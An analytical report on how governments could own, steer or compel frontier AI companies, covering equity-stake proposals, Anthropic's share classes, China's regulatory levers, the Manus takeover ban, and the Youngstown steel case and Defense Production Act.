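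The Sanders proposal would give the state half of a company's voting shares. That would normally make the state the dominant owner, which is close to nationalisation, although special share classes can prevent this. A donated 5 per cent stake, by contrast, could sit in a fund that never votes its shares.

None of these plans appears to have led to a transfer of shares by early December. Congress has not enacted the Sanders proposal. OpenAI's idea depended on its rivals agreeing to it, and none is known to have done so.

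Anthropic went public in November without giving the government a stake. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought the shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing, according to Anthropic (2026). The company did set aside about 5 per cent of its stock for the public good, but it put those shares in its own Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This makes it harder to argue that the company owes the public another 5 per cent, whether or not Anthropic meant the fund as an alternative to Altman's plan.

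The administration has had more success with companies that wanted its money. In May 2026 Commerce agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to nine companies working on quantum computing, including IBM, in exchange for shares. Anthropic raised about $118 billion, before fees, from its listing and the private sale. A developer that can raise that much does not need to trade shares for a grant, so the government would have to offer or threaten something else to get a stake.

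### What a stake in Anthropic could decide

A government that bought ordinary shares in Anthropic might gain little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Class A holders share the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares exist. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic, hold Class N shares. These have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but almost no votes.

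The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors through its own special share. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders hold enough votes to decide it. Trustees choose their own successors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so a shareholder cannot gain control of the trust by buying stock.

If the government owned a fraction of the Class A shares, its share of the general vote would be that fraction multiplied by 49.9 per cent. In the last column of the table, the government instead has a golden share, with no money attached, that lets it veto the release of new models and moving the company abroad.

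| | 5% of Class A | 10% of Class A | 49% of Class A | Golden share only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General vote | 2.5% | 5.0% | 24.5% | None |
| Directors it can elect alone | None | None | None | None |
| Release of a model | No say | No say | No say | Can block |
| Moving the company abroad | Founders can outvote it | Founders can outvote it | Founders can outvote it | Can block |
| Share of the profits | Small | Larger | Very large | None |

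Even if the government owned every Class A share, it would have only 49.9 per cent of the votes. According to the filing, investors in this class "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. A Class A stake of the size Sanders wants would therefore give the government an enormous income but no control over the board, unless Congress also overrode the company's charter.

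There are two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A government with 49 per cent of Class A would then have 49 per cent of the whole vote, and would probably win because some small shareholders never vote. The founders' share also disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Either event could let a government with 49 per cent choose three directors, but the trust would still choose four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company after enough founders have left. For now, he notes, founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but outside shareholders cannot.

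A minority stake would also give a government some legal rights, though these would not let it decide when a model is released. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors fail to do this, and in a listed company $2 million of stock is enough to qualify. A government with 5 per cent could therefore sue over a reckless release, although courts usually leave business judgments to directors. With 49 per cent, it would be close to having a veto over charter changes that specifically harm Class A shares, since Delaware generally requires a separate vote of the affected class.

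Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The government would have to persuade shareholders to donate shares on that scale or Congress to pay for them, and it would still have no seat on the board.

### What a golden share would change

A golden share lets a government block a decision however the other shareholders vote. Even if the trust, the founders and every Class A holder wanted to release a model, the government could stop them. It would not need to invest in the company, and it could leave managers to run everything else.

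A release veto would also give officials influence over matters the charter doesn't cover. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, delaying it by a month would cost the company about $560 million. Officials could offer to approve the release sooner if Anthropic loosened its usage policy, gave an agency early access or reserved more computing power for government work. They could not use the veto to directly force Anthropic to train a model for weapons, but the company would have a strong reason to bargain.

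A veto over model releases would come up far more often than the US Steel veto over plant closures, because frontier developers release new models several times a year and steelmakers rarely close plants. Each launch could become a negotiation. A veto over relocation would matter less often, but it would remove one of the few threats a company can make against its home government. China gets comparable influence over some technology companies through "special management shares", which are often only 1 per cent of the stock.

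The government's main difficulty would be getting the golden share. Changing Anthropic's charter normally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders, and the founders can block it. Nippon accepted the US Steel terms because it needed government approval for its takeover. Anthropic has no such deal pending, but it depends on export rules and government customers, and June's licence requirement showed how quickly officials can interrupt its sales. It might accept a narrow veto with a deadline and written reasons if the alternative were another shutdown.

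### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns part of a company it regulates gains financially when it treats that company gently. Suppose a public fund held a 5 per cent stake in Anthropic, worth about $70 billion, and a safety agency was considering whether to delay one of the company's models. If the delay cut the share price by a tenth, the fund would lose about $7 billion. Politicians who had promised voters a dividend would probably care about that loss, even if the agency's staff did not.

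The conflict can also harm competitors. If the state owned shares in OpenAI but not in a smaller rival, it could profit by refusing the rival a licence or contract. Altman's proposal for equal stakes would reduce favouritism among the leading companies, but it would not protect start-ups outside the fund or developers that release their models for free. The fund would also still profit when the whole industry avoided an expensive rule.

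In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. This gives the government a financial reason to approve more of these exports, without reducing any danger they pose.

Supporters of a wealth fund can reply that a passive investor only shares the gains. The fund could hold non-voting shares like Anthropic's Class N, have independent managers and be barred from contact with regulators. The government already has a financial interest in these companies because it collects 21 per cent of their taxable profits through the federal corporate income tax, and few people think this prevents it from regulating profitable businesses.

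The tax comparison is the stronger part of this reply, and it shows that a small stake would not create an entirely new problem. But a company's share price responds at once to an official's decision, while the effect on tax revenue is slow and hard to see. Regular dividends would also give millions of households a reason to object to a delay. Removing the fund's votes does not help much, because the conflict comes from the money. A golden share has the reverse problem, because the official who holds it gains nothing when the company prospers but can use the veto for political ends, and shareholders cannot outvote it.

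### What happened when other states held minority stakes

Research on earlier state shareholdings partly supports both sides. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2013) studied listed Brazilian companies in which the national development bank held minority stakes. The stakes were associated with higher returns on assets, and with more investment by companies that had good opportunities but little access to finance. The benefits were smaller for members of large business groups and faded as Brazil's financial institutions improved.

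This is evidence against the idea that any state shareholding damages a company. But the gains seem to have come mainly from providing scarce capital, and a developer that can raise more than $100 billion in a week hardly lacks capital. A donated stake would also give the company no capital.

The European evidence is less favourable. *Government Ownership and Corporate Governance* (Borisova, Brockman and colleagues, 2012) compared listed companies in 14 countries and found that state ownership generally went with poorer corporate governance, though it went with better governance in common-law countries such as Britain. Golden shares were particularly damaging. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of state ownership from governments' reasons for keeping a stake, since they tend to hold on to politically sensitive companies. This limits the reassurance that the common-law result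 offers the United States. Neither study measured whether companies made safer products, which would be the main purpose of a veto over AI releases.

The Brazilian mining company Vale shows how separate state-linked holdings can add up to government influence over a company. Brazil's government kept golden shares in Vale after privatising it in 1997. These let it veto changes to matters such as the company's name and headquarters, but not the choice of chief executive. The state development bank and the pension funds of state companies also held large stakes. After Vale laid off workers in the 2008 financial crisis, the government pressed it to protect jobs and invest in Brazilian steelmaking, and in 2011 the bank and the pension funds helped to replace the chief executive, Roger Agnelli. Anthropic's founders could outvote a similar group of shareholders today, but a developer with one class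 of ordinary shares would have much less protection.

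## How China steers private AI companies without owning them

The Chinese government's best-known stakes in private technology companies are very small, often 1 per cent of a single subsidiary. Most of its influence comes from Communist Party committees inside firms, approval of AI services before launch, control over computing power, limits on staff travel and reviews of foreign takeovers. No single law covers all of these. The national legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

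### One per cent and a board seat

China's version of a golden share is called a special management share. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups buying these shares to demand at least 1 per cent of the company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). A year later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered online news services to adopt the special management share system, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares*.

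ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold 1 per cent of its main domestic subsidiary to a state-backed internet fund in April 2021. A government official, Wu Shugang, joined the subsidiary's board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. In January 2023 a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao. The subsidiary's new director had the same name as a mid-level CAC official. People familiar with the deal told The Irish Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser.

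One director can't outvote the rest of a board, so the right to review content probably matters more than the board seat. But outsiders often don't know which rights came with a stake. A student brief published by GW Law says the shares give the state control, "or at least the option of it". Golden shares are also concentrated in media businesses. The state's share in Alibaba is in the entertainment arm, which brought in about 4 per cent of group revenue, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. A director there has no formal say over Alibaba's Qwen models, which another part of the group develops.

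### Party committees

Chinese Communist Party rules call for a branch in any workplace with three or more full party members, and company law requires firms to provide what the branch needs for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. The formal role of a party organisation in a private company is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, and it has no legal power to overrule the directors.

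The party's role in a private company can grow under pressure from a regulator, as it did at ByteDance. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in an open letter and promised to strengthen party work in the company and increase its content-checking staff from 6,000 to 10,000. The app stayed closed. It is hard to tell what the company's party committee changed afterwards, because it meets in private.

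### Filing before release

China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and synthetic media in 2022, then drafted rules for generative AI in 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces how academics, officials and journalists shaped these rules, and identifies information control as a central goal. Under the final 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion. Models used only for research or inside a company are exempt.

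For the assessment, a technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse. These requirements directly affect when a developer releases a model and what safeguards it uses.

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the government approved it and several competitors' chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, so filing delays launches more often than it prevents them, though the regulator does not publish rejections. Newer rules can still stop a product. Some large platforms suspended human-like role-play agents while reviewing compliance,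 according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*.

Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's AI rules give the public little protection and also help the industry by providing information and coordinating those involved. If so, not every filing should count as a loss of independence. A start-up with an accepted filing can show customers and local officials that Beijing has no objection to its product.

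### Computing power and government customers

The state can influence what companies build by supplying computing power and buying their services. Triolo's Cairo Review article describes plans for government purchases of computing services, leasing of computers and testing of models, while officials press state-owned enterprises to invest in computing.

Subsidies can come with conditions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half, but only if they used Chinese chips. ByteDance and Alibaba could still decide how to divide their computing power between training models and serving customers, but they had a reason to choose chips their engineers might not have preferred.

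The Chinese government apparently harmed DeepSeek, a company it wants to help, by steering it towards domestic chips. The same newspaper had reported in August 2025 that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Training reportedly failed several times, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The launch planned for May was delayed. This account relies on unnamed sources.

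Government purchasing gives officials less influence over a company that publishes its model weights. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's model. A city can run such a model without paying the developer, so the developer has little to lose if the city stops using it.

### Limits on staff travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials feared that Western companies would recruit these employees, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report reprinted by ChinaTechNews.

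Border rules that took effect on 15 September gave officials a clearer legal basis for stopping citizens from leaving China if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. A citizen who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can face an exit ban of six months to three years after returning, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

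No public count exists of the AI researchers affected, and no case of one being stopped under the September rules appears to have been reported publicly. Employees may be cautious anyway, because a researcher who wants to attend a conference in Singapore has to consider whether a conversation there could count as a technology export. China's travel limits keep its own citizens away from foreign employers. The American order of June 2026 kept foreigners away from a model, but it had a similar effect on the company, which in both cases loses some control over who works on its models and with whom they can collaborate.

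### The review of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The price was more than $2 billion.

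China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus on 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) thinks the ban was probably the first publicly reported one on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 security review rules.

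The buyer was American, and the company it was buying was registered in Singapore. The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than of any particular company, which let officials focus on the Chinese origins of the technology and founders instead of the Singapore registration. China's foreign investment law makes such decisions final, so the parties could not appeal to a court.

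The order eventually worked. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the period after the sale, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the company was operating under its original founders by September. Reuters had reported in July that the Chinese technology group Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder. The government took away the founders' choice of buyer without taking a share in the company or replacing its managers.

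### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December.

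Under Chinese law, companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Prohibited technologies include AI that generates malicious code, large models trained on "core data" (the law's most sensitive data category), and high-performing agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work.

The restrictions affect far more commercial products. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Guangzhou magazine, explains that the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

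- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The ranking condition is odd because a company could become subject to controls, or escape them, when a competitor releases a model, even if the company's own model hasn't changed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is in the top ten.

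A company's obligations also depend on how the model reaches foreigners. The commerce ministry explained this in answers to reporters, published by the financial news site 金融界 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How a restricted model or its technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API (a connection for other software), app, website or online service | Not controlled |
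| As a lightweight version on a user's own device | Not controlled |
| Through weights, code or papers already public | Not controlled |
| Through a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |

The draft is therefore much less disruptive for ordinary customers than the American order of June. Foreign buyers who turned to Chinese models after the Fable shutdown could keep using them online. An Alibaba engineer could also publish a new model, but the company would have to file before releasing a restricted one. The ministry promises near-immediate export in such cases. Even so, officials would learn from the filing what is about to leave the country, and they could later make the automatic licence harder to get.

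Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, including for exports they have started but not finished.

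The rule on foreign owners would catch another sale like that of Manus before it closed. The new list also makes the travel rules stricter in effect, because employees can break the export rules in more ways when the list covers more technologies.

### Why seize a company that already obeys?

Triolo argues that Beijing has little need to nationalise its AI companies because it can already direct them through reviews, data rules, filing requirements, purchasing and informal guidance. Even in a crisis, he expects it to start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control of computing power. He thinks it would take ownership only if those measures failed, or if a company became both central to the country and unmanageable, for example by resisting state guidance on military or security uses.

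The Manus case supports the argument, since a planning agency undid a sale worth more than $2 billion with one sentence. But Manus was a start-up with no comparable importance to the state. No leading Chinese developer appears to have publicly refused a military demand as Anthropic did, so nobody has seen how Beijing would treat an indispensable company that defied it. Triolo finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs work closely with the country's military industry. If they don't, such a confrontation is less likely for now.

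The counterargument is that constant direction damages the companies the state depends on. Frontier developers need excellent engineers, contact with foreign researchers and freedom to experiment. Triolo warns of "gradual over-steering", in which companies lose these advantages without a state takeover.

Manus also gives this some support, because the company had left China before the government intervened. It probably had commercial reasons as well, including access to American investors and customers. The review may have given companies a stronger incentive to leave, and to leave earlier. A founder who wants to be free to sell to a foreign company now has a reason to set up abroad from the start, before there is any Chinese technology for officials to control.

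Chinese models are nevertheless close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These gaps suggest that state direction has not crippled the industry, especially since Chinese companies also lack the best American chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead.

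The gap doesn't show how well Chinese companies would have done with less direction. DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei chips delayed it by some months, about as long as the whole gap that Raschka measured. Most of the travel and export measures date from 2026, which is too recent for them to have had much effect on the models now on sale. If researchers leave or avoid Chinese companies because of these measures, the damage would take years to appear.

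There is less evidence on the effects of special management shares. No published study appears to compare companies before and after the state bought one. ByteDance continued to grow after 2021 and built Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, so the share did not ruin it. But in those years Beijing also penalised the whole technology industry and then eased off, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. A useful study would compare the products, content and profits of subsidiaries that had such a share with those of similar subsidiaries that did not.

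### What the companies still decide

Chinese developers seem to choose for themselves whether to publish their model weights. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change it, and Moonshot and Alibaba have also published weights, while Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. If Beijing dictated this decision, the companies would probably behave more alike. Official support for open source makes publishing easier, and the draft controls would reinforce that support by exempting technology that is already public, an exemption ERNIE 5.0 cannot use.

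Chinese AI companies also compete on price. On one day in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its models free. Low prices have since helped Chinese models win customers abroad. The companies choose their own model designs and most of their products, although a service for the Chinese public has to pass the filing process.

Companies may also have some influence over the rules. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft did not restrict online access, and the ministry said it had listened to the main companies beforehand. The companies may have talked officials out of the idea, or officials may only have postponed it.

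Outsiders can find out much less about how these decisions are made in China than in the United States. Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes from court records, including emails between the two sides. Nothing similar exists for Manus, where the government gave no reasons and the parties had no right of appeal. When a Chinese company delays a model or drops a feature, outsiders usually cannot tell whether its managers changed their minds or an official called them.

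## The 1952 steel seizure and the legal limits on compelling or taking a company

A company in the United States, unlike the parties to the Manus sale, can ask a court whether the government had the power it used. In the leading case, President Harry Truman took over most of the steel industry in April 1952 to stop a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no power to do so. The ruling limits what a president can do to a company without authorization from Congress. Congress can still grant presidents more power, as it had already done in the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic.

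### Truman's seizure of the mills

In early 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea, and the government was controlling wages and prices to restrain inflation. A federal board recommended a pay rise for steelworkers. The companies refused to pay it unless they could raise steel prices by more than officials would allow, and the union called a strike for 9 April.

Hours before the planned walkout, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run the plants of 87 steel companies. He cited the national emergency he had declared in December 1950 and the American troops in Korea, according to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Order 10340 (1952)*. The union told its members to stay at work.

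Very little changed inside the mills. Under section 4 of the Truman Library's copy of *Executive Order 10340*, the companies' managements "shall continue their functions" unless Sawyer instructed otherwise. They went on collecting and paying out money in their companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends. In practice the managers kept deciding what to make and whom to sell it to. The episode is better described as a quasi-nationalisation than as a nationalisation, as people often call it, because the shareholders kept their shares and the managers kept their jobs.

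Sawyer wanted to take over the decision on pay. On 23 April he asked the head of the Economic Stabilization Agency to draft changes to the terms of employment in the seized mills, according to a letter in the case papers published by Lone Dissent. But when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' challenge in early May, it barred him from changing those terms without the agreement of both sides. The government therefore held the mills for eight weeks without settling the dispute that led it to seize them.

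### The ruling and Jackson's three categories

On 2 June the Court ruled six to three for the companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised this seizure. Two laws, including the DPA, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not met those conditions, and his lawyers called the DPA's procedure too cumbersome for a crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes.

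Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought a president had to be able to keep an army at war supplied with steel until Congress decided what to do. Truman had reported the seizure to Congress at once and promised to accept its decision. Vinson's argument is reasonable for emergency action lasting a few days, but it gets weaker every week that Congress does nothing.

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

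- **Congress has authorised the action**, openly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
- **Congress has opposed the action**, openly or by implication. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and survives only if the Constitution gives it to the president alone.

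Jackson thought Congress had opposed seizures like Truman's. A president who seized an AI company today would face much the same problem. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Government lawyers could answer that letting a power lapse is not the same as forbidding it. They might also point to the military draft law, which still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders. But Congress wrote that law for "articles or materials", so it is hard to apply to software.

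An order that the DPA covers would have the backing of Congress and be much harder to challenge. Most of the legal argument over the threat to Anthropic is therefore about what the act covers.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

**Priority orders** require a company to fill the government's orders before its others, and the government pays for the work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this power as the act's main tool, which agencies use regularly, including for software. A frontier developer might have to process the army's requests before a bank's, which would matter most when computing power is short.

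**Allocation** goes further by letting a president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as seem necessary for national defence, and make capable companies accept contracts. During the Korean War the government used it to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that governments have barely used it since. A president could try to use it to reserve part of a developer's computing power for defence work.

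To use these powers in civilian markets, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting civilian supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Computing power could plausibly meet that test, but access to a model probably could not, because the developer can run more copies whenever it has spare computers.

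**Information demands** are the only DPA power a president is known to have formally used on AI developers. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report when they trained models using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order. Republicans had called the reporting requirements overreach. The requirements were much milder than Hegseth's threat, because they let officials see what a company was doing but not stop it.

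**Voluntary agreements**, which companies can refuse to join, let competitors work together on defence needs under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. Manufacturers and distributors used one to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. AI developers could use one to share findings about dangerous abilities, or perhaps to delay certain models together, which might otherwise break antitrust law.

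Another part of the act provides money. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries, none of which has to take the money.

Most of these powers will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. They were due to end on 30 September, but a stopgap spending bill extended them (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). By 30 November, Congress had not passed a replacement for the stopgap (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. The power to make voluntary agreements has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service,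 *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, so the bill would restrict them less than it seems to. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August.

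### Claude without its usage policy

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA, he could have been demanding either the existing Claude without the usage restrictions in its contract or a Claude retrained to refuse less. Nobody tested either demand in court. Within days the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply-chain-risk designation, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026).

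For the existing model, the government would argue that it wanted the same product on different terms, since the weights and abilities would be identical and the allocation power lets a president attach conditions. It could add that Anthropic already sold Claude Gov under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get, so the policy can be separated from the product.

Anthropic would say that no customer could buy Claude without its two remaining restrictions, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a Claude without them would be a new product. DPA regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override both exceptions, so they would not protect Anthropic from a determined administration.

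Anthropic's other argument rests on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a vast new power. The Supreme Court relied on it early in 2026 to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and three justices found no exception for national security laws. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren made a political version of the argument, saying Congress passed the DPA to mobilise the economy, not to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies".

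Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power tilts this question towards the government. That seems right, because Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct private production, whereas the law used to justify the tariffs did not mention them. The Pentagon would have gained a great deal by winning, since only the refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model would have remained.

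### Compelled retraining

An order to train those refusals out would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker argues that if Congress wanted to make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take the broader view that the government can make a company accept such contracts.

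The act's text does give the government some support, because it defines "services" to include developing critical technology. The government could also argue that Anthropic already supplies the service of adapting models for national security agencies, since that is how it made Claude Gov.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to have courts make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests, saying the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts enforce their orders. The DPA is a stronger basis because it expressly allows compulsion, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something the company considers dangerous.

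The government would also face a practical difficulty, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab. An order for ventilators can specify how many to make and how they should perform. But the government might struggle to specify a model that is just as capable but refuses less, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its intelligence. If the new model turned out worse, a court would have to decide whether Anthropic had tried and failed or had disobeyed.

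Compelled retraining might also violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that choosing the values in Claude's constitution resembles editing a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some of social media companies' choices about what their algorithms display are protected expression.

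Several justices in that case doubted how far the principle extends. The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court allowed Congress to require universities to admit military recruiters or lose federal money. Students would not assume that a law school agreed with every recruiter on campus, and an officer is similarly unlikely to read a list of targets from Claude as Anthropic's opinion about war. Anthropic's argument would be much stronger if officials tried to change what Claude tells the public about politics or morality. Even if courts treated training as speech, they might decide that military need justified compelling it.

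Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, called the administration's threat probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history. The June export order fits that description better, because it took two models offline. A DPA threat can work without any order. Refusing a formal order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Managers who don't want to risk losing in court may settle before an order is issued. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic. Anthropic did not change its answer after the threat.

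### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but paying compensation does not make an unauthorised seizure lawful. The steel companies won because Truman had no power to seize the mills. If Congress authorised the seizure of an AI company, the remaining legal fight would be largely about compensation.

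Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In February 2026 Anthropic was worth about $380 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Taking all of its shares would have cost roughly that much, or about 500 times the $750 million in uncommitted money that the DPA's fund is allowed to hold. At November's offer price, the shares would have cost about $1.4 trillion. Officials couldn't expect to pay less by driving down the company's value first, because courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the government's plan to take the property.

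A temporary seizure would cost less, but the government would still have to pay compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government compensate a mining company for losses from a pay rise that officials had ordered while they controlled its mine. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the government also owed compensation for the customers a laundry in Omaha lost when the army occupied it for several years. A frontier developer could lose customers much faster than a laundry if the government took over its computers for a year.

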